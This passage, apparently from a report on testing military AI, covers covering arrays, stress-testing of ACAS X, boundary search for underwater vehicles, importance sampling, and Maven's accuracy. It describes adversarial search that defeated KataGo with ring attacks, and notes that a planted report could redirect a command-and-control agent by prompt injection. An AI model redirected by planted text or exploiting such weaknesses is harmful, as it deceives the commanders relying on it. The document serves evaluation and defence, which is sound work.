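All the counts so far start from a set list of factors, but wars add new ones. Suppose the enemy fields a new kind of smoke, which can be absent or at one of three densities. The drone then has 13 factors instead of 12, which adds about 50 million combinations that the earlier trials did not cover.

A system's own side can also change the situations it must handle. The Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous aircraft that navigates by satellite, designed for surveillance in a minor conflict. Commanders may later need it in a major one, where the enemy blocks the signal. A ground vehicle built for American roads with painted lanes may have to drive on the left in Britain, or on roads with no markings. Testing against the original requirements then becomes partly obsolete. The department also considers vehicles that keep learning in service.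 One that gets stuck on fallen branches might learn to avoid brown surfaces, and testers would then have to check how it behaves on every other kind of brown ground.

Demonstrations are especially likely to hide this problem. The safety researcher David Woods calls the gap between a demonstration and real use "Doyle's catch", after the control engineer John Doyle. Simulation and rapid prototyping have made it relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything under sufficiently idealised conditions. To work outside the demonstration, the system must handle everything the organisers left out. A drone that finds every tank in a simulated valley may do so partly because the simulation contains no smoke, livestock or burnt-out vehicles.

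### Covering arrays

The best reply to the combinatorial problem is that testers don't need to try every combination of factors if each failure depends on only a few. They can instead use a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of values for every group of that many factors.

Here is one for three of the drone's factors, each with two levels:

| Test | Sun | Ground | Tank |
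|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Bare | In the open |
| 2 | High | Snow | Half hidden |
| 3 | Low | Bare | Half hidden |
| 4 | Low | Snow | In the open |

There are eight possible combinations, but these four tests cover every pair of levels, such as low sun with snow or snow with a half-hidden tank. If any two conditions together always make the drone fail, one of the tests will reveal it. None of the four tests combines low sun, snow and a half-hidden tank, the edge case that made the drone mistake a tank for a shed. To be sure of finding a failure that needs three conditions, testers have to cover every set of three.

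Covering every combination of two or three factors, rather than of all factors, reduces the number of tests needed by more as the number of factors grows. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) describes a factory system with 20 controls and ten settings for each. It has 10^20 combinations, but 180 tests cover every pair of settings. For ten factors with two settings each, 13 tests cover every combination of settings for any three factors, compared with 1,024 tests for every combination of all ten.

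For the drone's 12 factors with four levels each, a little arithmetic gives the range in which the smallest covering array must lie:

| Combinations to cover | How many there are | Fewest tests that could be enough | Tests that are certainly enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two factors | 1,056 | 16 | 108 |
| Any four factors | 126,720 | 256 | about 3,000 |
| Any six factors | 3,784,704 | 4,096 | about 62,000 |
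| All 12 factors | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |

Any six factors, with four levels each, have 4^6 = 4,096 combinations, and each test covers one of them, so at least 4,096 tests are needed. If tests are chosen at random, each has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including a particular combination of six levels. After about 62,000 tests, the expected number of missed combinations falls below one, so at least one list of that length must miss none. The minimum number needed is therefore no more than about 62,000. Three more factors would multiply the total number of combinations of all factors by 64 but raise this upper limit only to about 69,000. Running 62,000 trials would take more than 40 years on the test range but about a minute in simulation.

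The usefulness of combinatorial testing depends on how many factors must combine to cause a failure. Kuhn and colleagues report that in one web server, a single value triggered about 40% of failures, a combination of two triggered another 30%, and almost 90% involved three or fewer. NIST also reviewed 15 years of medical device recalls and found one fault that required four conditions, including a charged battery and exactly 31 elapsed days. No fault in these studies required seven conditions, and NIST's *Combinatorial testing* says researchers have not found one since.

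NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. If every failure involves at most six factors, then covering all sets of six is in a sense equivalent to testing everything. NIST describes such tests as "effectively exhaustive" but adds that they are not guaranteed to find all defects. Kuhn and colleagues also report practical results from ten commercial projects in which two teams tested the same program. The teams that covered all pairs of factors found 2.4 times as many defects per hour as the teams that chose tests by hand, and 13% more in total.

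### Whether the interaction rule holds for learned systems

NIST also recommends the approach for autonomous systems. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* suggests covering sets of five to seven factors. It cites a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. Testers can also use the method to check which combinations an existing set of tests has missed. NIST highlights a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, in which covering sets of three factors found every type of fault in automated driving systems, while random testing and guided search did not do so in every experiment. Even so, NIST calls testing systems with neural networks an unsolved problem.

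One reason to be cautious about applying the interaction rule to image models is that it comes from software in which programmers write conditions such as "if altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2", and few such conditions contain more than six parts. An image model has no such hand-written conditions. Its output depends on thousands of pixels at once, and it may fail because of a texture or reflection that no tester would name as a factor. A covering array gives no guarantee about factors it omits or values between its levels.

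The rule may be weaker even for some conventional software. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing (2020)* examined train control programs with artificial faults inserted. On average, tests covering every pair of inputs found 52% of the faults, those covering every set of three found 57%, and those covering every set of four found 60%. The researchers call the results inconclusive, and they did not try sets of five or six. But the gain from each extra input was small, and they suspect that tests would find more faults if they accounted for timing and the system's state. Artificial faults may also differ from real programming mistakes.

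Learned systems are also inconsistent. If a combination of conditions makes the drone fail 40% of the time, a single test has a 60% chance of missing the problem, and testers would need six tries to bring that below 5%. Larger covering arrays partly solve this. If each factor has four levels, an array that covers every combination of six factor settings tests each combination of three at least 64 times, while the other factors vary. It may still test a particular combination of six only once.

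Arif and colleagues provide direct evidence about learned models. They tested five models, which processed handwritten digits, small photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of written questions. For each model, they measured accuracy under every combination of one or two disturbances, then trained a second model to predict accuracy under three. Across groups of tests, the predictions were off by less than 7% overall, but the largest error in the group with the most severe disturbances was about 11 percentage points. This suggests that much of the effect of three disturbances can be predicted from tests of one or two, which is what we would expect from the interaction rule.

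The method cannot support a claim of reliability. An error of seven points is small for comparing models, but far too large to show that a drone fails in less than 1% of cases. The method also predicted average accuracy over many images, not which images a model will get wrong. Arif and colleagues warn that it may mislead where three or more disturbances interact in ways that tests of pairs do not reveal, and they recommend adding some tests of three disturbances at once when testers suspect this. They intend the method for exploring disturbances that testers have already chosen, and it does not apply to attacks that use the model's own mathematics to calculate the most damaging change to an image.

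For these reasons, covering arrays work best alongside other methods. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) use them for discrete factors, such as the type of car ahead, and use a guided search for continuous ones. They also note that testers usually add random tests, in case a fault arises only from a combination of more factors than the array covers.

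### Too many to test, or impossible to list

Writers often call edge cases unlimited, which can mean two things. Some sets of situations are finite but too large to test in full, while others are impossible to list because nobody can name all the factors in advance.

The drone's 16.8 million combinations are finite, and so are its possible sequences if the mission has a fixed length and the testers divide it into steps. Faster simulators help with sets like these, and covering arrays may shrink them to a manageable size. A large count alone is therefore weak evidence that edge cases are effectively unbounded. Engineers have good reason to trust a pocket calculator, for example, even though it also has more possible inputs than anyone could try.

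No covering array contains a factor that its designers didn't think of, such as a new kind of smoke, mission or trick, and a faster computer only works through the existing list sooner. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* concludes that the world in which a car drives is too complex and open for anyone to anticipate all rare cases. The argument is stronger for a battlefield, where each side tries to create situations that the other has not anticipated. However long the testers' list is, the system may meet something that isn't on it, and this is the better reason to call edge cases effectively unbounded.

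Testers cannot list every type of situation in the long tail, but the Good–Turing formula lets them estimate how often unlisted types will turn up, as long as future encounters come from the same source as past ones. People and machines both handle many situations they have never met, so a system will not necessarily fail at everything new. But testers cannot establish that it will handle new situations by working through an open-ended list.

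### AI agents in command and control

AI agents make the possible situations even harder to list. An agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using software tools. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network and promised to test it rigorously. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

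Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked what such testing takes for granted. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test and arrived at eight assumptions:

| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How agents weaken it |
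|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can describe the relevant behaviour and sort it into classes | Agents devise new actions to reach a goal |
| Known inputs | They can specify the inputs when they design the test | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| Fixed connections | The tools and services are settled before deployment | New tools and agents can join later |
| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step depends on earlier steps, so small differences grow |
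| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a software update |
| Stable objectives | The goal stays the same throughout | Agents reorder priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | One agent's output becomes another's input |
| Supervision | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Agents act quickly, change over time and work in groups |

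Richard and colleagues reasoned from published descriptions of test methods and agents, and ran no experiments. Classified programmes may already deal with some of these problems. The analysis is therefore better evidence that the assumptions are doubtful than of how often agents will fail because of them. Richard and colleagues think narrower claims about agents can still be supported.

Memory mainly affects how long a test result stays valid. In one scenario, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences with the actual sightings and does not mark which is which. By the tenth watch, the agent is working from material that did not exist when testers examined it. Nobody has changed the software, so current practice does not call for a new test. Testers could clear the memory before every watch, but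 the agent would then lose the continuity that made it useful.

Testers have less control over a test when the agent can use tools. The maritime agent chooses which radars and reports to consult. If testers jam one radar and the agent switches to other sources, they can't tell whether the jamming or the new sources changed the result. Some of what the agent retrieves may also come from the enemy. Language models can treat text in a document as an instruction, so a planted report could redirect the agent even if it is correctly formatted.

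An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible paths, as many as the factory system has combinations of settings. The factory's testers could cover every pair of settings with 180 tests because they could set all 20 controls. The agent's testers can set the starting conditions, but the agent then chooses each tool in response to the last result. The testers cannot simply specify one tool for step 3 and another for step 17, so they cannot build a covering array of paths in the usual way.

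Testers also cannot easily sort an agent's actions into classes and test one from each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both reassign a single unit, so a tester who sorts by type of action would group them together and might check only the maintenance move. Richard and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty less to the larger number of inputs than to the weaker description of what the system may do, which makes testing agents more like the problem of lists that nobody can complete.

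When AI agents divide up a task, the group can fail even if no single agent makes a mistake. Suppose a planning agent assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three others. Each returns a sound plan, but the supply plan assumes that a brigade stays where it is and the strike plan assumes that it moves. Separate tests of the three agents would not reveal the conflict. Testing the whole group could reveal it, but the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the results vary a great deal between runs. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

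A human supervisor might catch the conflict between the plans, but agents that delegate to each other work faster and produce more to check, and the supervisor has the least time to intervene when the fighting is most intense. An officer may approve nearly every recommendation because the agents are reliable or because approval has become routine. The approval rate alone cannot show which, so Richard and colleagues suggest recording each rejection and the reason for it.

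## Simulation studies: programs that search for failures

Even a fast simulator can't run every sequence of events, so testers use a search program to choose which ones to run. The program sets the conditions for a simulated mission, measures how close the system came to failing and uses the result to choose the next conditions. Such programs have found failures that random simulation and years of public use had missed. How much the results show about reliability depends on how the program picks its cases and how closely the simulator matches the real world.

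### The most probable path to a failure

Adaptive stress testing treats the system's surroundings as an opponent that controls gusts of wind, sensor errors and the actions of other people. In a simulated road test, an opponent with unlimited freedom could make an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment, causing a crash that no driver could avoid. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

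The search program gives each simulated run a score:

score = Σ ln p(xₜ | sₜ) + R, if the run ends in failure

score = Σ ln p(xₜ | sₜ) − d, if it does not

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, p(xₜ | sₜ) is its probability given the situation at that step, R is a fixed reward for causing a failure, and d is the distance by which the system avoided failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose one path to failure needs three disturbances with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Their product is 0.01, and its natural logarithm adds −4.6 to the score. Another path needs disturbances with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5, which add −9.9, so the first path scores higher. Before any run has failed, d lets the program distinguish a near miss from a safe flight.

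The program builds a tree of possible disturbances. At each point it has visited before, it usually follows the branch with the best average score, after adding a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new point, it adds that point to the tree and finishes the run with random disturbances. It then updates the scores of all the branches it used, so later runs concentrate on the promising ones.

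Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled software, so the search program could not read their internal state and instead controlled the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds reproduce the same flight, so engineers could also replay each failure.

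A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The program searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, simulating each one 2,000 times, and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of them. In 100 encounters among three aircraft, it found near mid-air collisions in 25. Random simulation found none when Lee and colleagues gave it the same computing time as the search.

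The encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and the program then chose how the pilots flew, so the 18% is not a failure rate. For comparison, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated nearly six million encounters, and a later prototype had near-collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000. The older system, TCAS, had them in about 2.2.

The individual failures were more useful to the developers than the percentage. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the aircraft that had been above started its climb from below the other. In another, three aircraft each received conflicting messages from the other two. The system told all three to keep the same vertical speed, and they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

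The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, the program found 28 near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When it searched for the reverse, it found 39. Armies could use this kind of search whenever they retrain a model. For the drone, the program would look for tanks that the old model found but the retrained one misses.

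The most probable failure is only as credible as the probabilities in the simulator. In this simulator, the radar had no noise and pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. Pilots also received no early warning of nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues judged some sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer than the simulator implied. A more serious problem in war is that the score favours likely enemy actions, when an enemy may choose a tactic because it is unusual. Favouring likely events makes sense for wind, because gusts occur regardless of whether they would make the drone fail. Testers could keep the probability term for weather and replace it for enemy actions with an estimate of how difficult or damaging each action would be for the enemy.

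### Mapping where performance changes

An officer who writes an operating envelope needs to know a few ways to make the system fail and also where its good performance ends. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed with Pentagon funding, searches for these boundaries. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes how the tool works and how engineers tried it at sea.

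The engineers first list the factors that can vary and the results that count as success. The tool runs a first batch of simulations and builds a rough model that predicts the result of any scenario from its nearest neighbours. It then picks new scenarios where neighbouring results differ and where it has few samples. After the last batch, it sorts the results into groups, such as "mission completed safely" and "mission completed but safety rule broken", and looks for pairs of nearly identical scenarios that fall into different groups.

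*Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes an example in which an underwater vehicle collides with an obstacle. Moving one obstacle by about a hundredth of the map's width makes the vehicle avoid the collision and abandon its waypoint. Because the two scenarios are so similar, engineers can usually tell which factor caused the change in behavior.

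In a larger study, Mullins varied 18 factors, including the start time, the positions of obstacles and the order of tasks. He submitted a million simulations chosen by the tool and another million spread evenly over the possible conditions. Compared with the evenly spread set, the tool's set had 20% fewer samples on the most common boundary and at least 50% more on the others. On average, though, the tool's samples were only about 10% closer to a boundary. Failures were also easy to find, because the engineers had designed the vehicle's software to make poor decisions so that every type of result would occur.

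Extra factors make boundaries much harder to find. On artificial test problems with known boundaries, the tool needed fewer than 1,000 samples with two factors and more than 10,000 to find 90% of the boundaries with three. Adding as many as ten factors that had no effect cut the share of samples near a boundary by about 90%. The share fell by only about 15% with a version of the tool that estimated how much each factor mattered.

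Random variation also blurs the boundaries. Mullins and colleagues ran one scenario three times with drifting navigation and changing currents. In one run the vehicle succeeded completely, in another it stayed safe but missed its objective, and in the third it reached its objective but entered a forbidden area. When they added enough noise to an artificial problem, every part of it looked like a boundary, and the search did no better than evenly spaced samples. Continuous measurements helped because the distance to a waypoint still showed where the vehicle changed its plan, even when navigation errors made success or failure almost random.

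In November 2017, the team took its results to the US Navy's test site at Keyport, Washington. The engineers had time for only 24 runs in the water, so they chose five pairs of scenarios from the 120,000 they had simulated. The two scenarios in each pair lay on opposite sides of a boundary. Before the runs, the engineers simulated many more scenarios close to the chosen ones to see what else the vehicle might do.

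The simulator's tide data bore almost no relation to the real currents, and its vehicle speed did not match the real vehicle's. Two pairs of scenarios still behaved as predicted, though bad weather limited one of them to a single run of each scenario. In a third pair, the vehicle abandoned a waypoint as expected but then took a different route. In the remaining two pairs, both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the engineers adjusted them, for instance by starting the vehicle with less power.

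Mullins counts the trial as a success because the vehicle showed every behaviour the team had set out to test. That seems fair for a tool meant to choose live tests. The simulated boundaries described less accurately where the vehicle would work, and an operating envelope copied straight from the simulator would have been wrong about two of the five.

### From a search to a failure rate

Searches that favour failures exaggerate how often they happen. Importance sampling corrects for this when testers know by how much. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) the probability with which the test picks it. After n runs, the estimated failure rate is

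(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it did not. Each failure counts in proportion to how much rarer it is in use than in the test.

Without this method, estimating a small failure rate takes a very large number of runs. If the true rate is p, the typical error in the estimate, as a share of p, is about

1 / √(np).

Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with an error of 10% takes 100 million runs, enough to expect 100 failures. A detailed simulator that completes one run a second would need more than three years to finish them.

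Suppose engineers have improved the drone so much that its only weakness is a half-hidden tank in snow with a low sun. Such a situation makes up one in 100,000 encounters, and the drone fails in 10% of them, so its failure rate is one in a million. The testers now make half of all simulated encounters half-hidden tanks in snow. They appear 50,000 times as often as in use, so each failure counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. In 1,900 runs the drone fails about 95 times, which gives

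95 / (50,000 × 1,900) = 1 in a million,

again with an error of about 10%.

Suppose the drone has a second weakness, unknown to the testers, and also fails in 10% of encounters with a tank behind a burning truck. These encounters are as rare as those with half-hidden tanks, so the drone's true failure rate is two in a million. The other half of the runs sample ordinary conditions in their usual proportions, and the chance that the 1,900 runs include a burning-truck failure is about one in 1,000. Nearly every test would therefore give an estimate of half the true rate, with a stated error of about 10%. If a test did include such a failure, its estimate would be about 500 times too high. The estimates would average out to the true rate over a huge number of tests, but no army runs the same test thousands of times.

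Importance sampling can therefore estimate a failure rate from a search only if testers know how common each sampled situation is in use and how often their program picks it. The program must also be likely enough to pick each situation in which the system can fail that a practical number of runs will include it. Adaptive stress testing does not meet these conditions on its own, because its search keeps changing what it samples.

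Feng, Sun and colleagues used the method in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) to estimate how often a self-driving car crashes. They trained a neural network to control the surrounding traffic. Most of the time, the other cars drive as cars do in recorded data. At selected moments, the network makes one of them attempt a dangerous maneuver, such as cutting in, with a probability it has learned. The program records that probability and uses it to weight any crash that follows.

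Such a network is difficult to train because dangerous events are rare in most driving. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In one experiment this discarded 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, while another network trained on all the data learned almost nothing.

They then compared the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

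| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

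On the tracks, a real car responded to virtual traffic. The speed-ups range from roughly 1,000 to more than 100,000 times, which could make an otherwise impossible test programme feasible in a few days.

The evidence for accuracy is strongest for the short highway, where Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million simulations with ordinary traffic. The car crashed about once in 6 million runs in these simulations and about once in 300 with the trained traffic, but after weighting, the two estimates agreed. Checking the track results this way would require driving more than 20 million runs. One variant of the method underestimated the crash rate. In that variant, the researchers trained the traffic on data it had just produced, and crashes became more frequent, which looked like progress.

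The estimate applies only to what the simulation varies. Feng and colleagues varied traffic and road layout but left out the weather. Their probabilities came from large datasets of ordinary driving, and armies have no similar data on how an enemy will behave in the next war.

Still, the method can help when probabilities are uncertain, because testers can change P(x) without running the simulations again. If snow and half-hidden tanks become 100 times as common in a winter campaign, each of the drone's 95 failures counts 100 times as much, and its estimated failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. Testers could report a range of failure rates for several plausible campaigns, as long as the drone fails equally often in those conditions wherever they occur.

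### Trained opponents in Go

The clearest evidence that a search can defeat a strong system comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's pieces. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opposing program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opposing program learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The attackers could run that network on any position but could not see its internal values.

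The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent led on points. Training the opponent took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

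The researchers repeated the search against the repaired program and found a different weakness. The new opponent lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human player. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the opponent generally plays badly and loses to human amateurs.

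KataGo's win forecasts gave little warning, usually staying above 99% for most of the game and often until one move before it lost the ring. After studying the games, a Go expert on the team used the same trick to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time. KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. In one, they spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and retraining KataGo. The table compares how often attackers won before and after a fresh search. The amount of look-ahead differed between tests, so only large differences in win rate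 are meaningful.

| Defence | Known attacker's wins | New or retrained attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 0 of 50 games | 47% |
| More of the same training, to December 2023 | None | 91% with a new trick, 65% with a ring |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few per cent | 81% |

Each defence worked against the attack its developers had in mind, but a new search found attacks that beat it. Most of these were variations on the ring, and a human would find them just as easy to stop. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of the latest attacks to the training data. Another retrained opponent still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which examined 65,536 positions per move.

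Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's image-style network with a transformer, the design behind most language models, to test whether the network's structure was to blame. Ring attacks beat that version too. The researchers suspect the cause is KataGo's training, in which it plays against itself and may never explore such positions properly. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, proposed a network that combines both designs so that it can take in the whole board. KataGo has since added support for transformers, mainly for their playing strength, but Tseng and colleagues' result suggests that switching to a transformer will not by itself remove the weakness.

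The defences had some effect. Attackers needed more computing power per win against the retrained versions, and they usually won less often when KataGo searched further ahead. Wang and colleagues think that with much more training of this kind, attacking KataGo could take too much computing power to be practical.

The same thing could happen with a military system. Suppose a search finds that the drone misses tanks under netting with a diamond pattern. The engineers add 500 pictures of such netting to the training data, and the drone then finds every tank in the original test. This shows that the drone can find tanks under diamond netting, but it may still miss tanks under striped netting. To test the repair, people who were not involved in it need to run a new search, with enough time to find other patterns that the drone misses.

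How closely Go resembles war is debatable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy game to defend, because an attacker has few legal moves and the program is far stronger than any human. An enemy on a battlefield has many more options but usually cannot practise against a copy of the system. It may not need one, because the ring attack also worked, though less often, against two other Go programs that the attacker had never trained against. An army that builds a planning aid on a public model may therefore be giving its enemy something to practise with.

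### New sources of scenarios

Searches for failures are harder to automate for decision aids, such as a model that drafts battle plans, because the quality of a plan is harder to measure than whether a collision occurred. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems does not cover aids that take no physical action.

Much of the published work on new search methods concerns cars. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) train a program to find complicated manoeuvres that make a self-driving system break a requirement. They compare it with earlier methods on efficiency and on the variety and quality of the failures found, and their results suggest that it can be an effective test tool. Variety matters because a program rewarded for one kind of crash may keep producing it, as the Go attackers kept using rings.

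Generative models can propose situations without engineers first listing the factors to vary. A language model can turn a sentence such as "a farmer tows an abandoned tank past a checkpoint at dusk" into instructions for a simulator. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data, can produce images or the movements of a whole convoy. These tools may help with the open-ended part of the problem, since they can combine ideas from large amounts of text or recorded data. But they are likely to favour what is common in that data, which does not include new enemy tactics.

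Their output also fits poorly into importance sampling. Testers would need to know how likely the model is to generate a particular scene and how often that scene occurs in war. The first is hard to calculate because many different sentences can describe the same scene. For now, generated scenarios are better for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen.

Rempe (2022), in *Generating Useful Accident Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, points out that even a perfect driver could not avoid certain simulated crashes, and that such scenarios are useless for judging or training a driving system. To check for similar cases with the drone, testers could show the same image to experienced analysts. If none of them can find the tank, retraining is unlikely to help, but the commander still needs to know that the drone can't detect tanks in those conditions.

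### Checking the simulator and the search

Testers need to confirm any failure they find in simulation. They can replay it to rule out a software fault in the simulator, then change the conditions slightly to see whether it persists. If the failure disappears when the sun moves by a tenth of a degree, a live test is unlikely to reproduce it. If it persists, they can try to reproduce it on the real system, as the engineers did at Keyport.

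This step is especially important for image recognition, since the drone's model may fail on simulated snow only because the snow looks artificial. The opposite error, in which the simulator leaves out something that causes real failures, is harder to notice. Testers can look for such gaps by checking whether the simulator reproduces failures from live trials. If it reproduces only three of ten, a search in that simulator will probably miss many real failures, however long it runs.

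Lee and colleagues' program found no near-collision in 82 two-aircraft encounters, but even within the simulator, they could not tell whether those encounters were safe or the program had missed something. It found more near-collisions when they gave it more time. Formal verification can settle the question for a mathematical model by checking every possible state or by proving that no failure can occur. But it becomes impractical as systems grow, so engineers often have to simplify the model or verify only part of the system.

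Testers can at least measure how good their search is. Mullins tried his tool on artificial problems whose boundaries he already knew, and testers can do something similar by planting weaknesses in copies of the system. Suppose they train 20 versions of the drone, each of which misses tanks in a different combination of conditions. If the search finds 18 of the 20 weaknesses, then finding none in the real drone is fairly good evidence against weaknesses of that kind, but if it finds only four, the same result is very weak evidence.

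## Controlled experiments: AI performance outside familiar conditions

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose in advance which conditions to vary, then measure how the system's accuracy changes. A search program, by contrast, looks for any conditions that make the system fail. Controlled experiments show how much a new landscape, season or viewing angle reduces accuracy, and sometimes why. In target recognition, the drop is often very large, and a model's stated confidence may not indicate it.

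### Maven and an Air Force recogniser

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images. Its best-known accuracy figures date from 2024, and Military Times repeated them in March 2026. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. According to War on the Rocks, the scores for Maven and the analysts come from the same evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

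Earlier episodes fit the same pattern. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, recounts that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its first deployment, in Somalia. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that the models later became good enough in deserts but dropped to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, they could not recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, and began to recover after engineers collected new satellite images and vendors retrained the models.

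Maven's team had no human baseline at first, and none of these accounts includes a score for analysts in the same bad weather, though they presumably did worse in it too. The 60% overall score depends on how often the weather was bad. If a fifth of the images were taken in bad weather and Maven got 30% of those right, it must have got 67.5% of the rest right.

According to War on the Rocks, no newer public figures exist, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap between Maven and the analysts has closed, widened or reversed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, says the project has made progress toward goals that include accuracy that will "meet or exceed" human performance. Its web page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, gives no numbers.

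The US Air Force had a similar experience with an experimental program for recognising missiles. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported in December 2021 on a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson. The program first performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but gave its answers with 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data.

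A demonstration with the first sensor would not have revealed any of this. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) make a similar point about the Pentagon's nine-level scale for rating new technology. An AI model can reach level 7, which requires a working prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

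Simpson did not say how many images the test used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the result does not show which of them caused the failure.

### Radar and thermal images with one condition changed

Researchers have separated such changes more carefully with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes an aircraft collects along its flight path. For decades they have mostly used MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. In the standard test, the radar looks down at 17 degrees in the training images and 15 degrees in the test images. Modern networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes harder MSTAR tests that use steeper angles, a different version of the same vehicle, or added noise.

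Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much of the 99% depends on the vehicle by blanking out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving only a strip of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge. A network trained on these images still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The ground evidently differs enough between vehicle types to help identify them.

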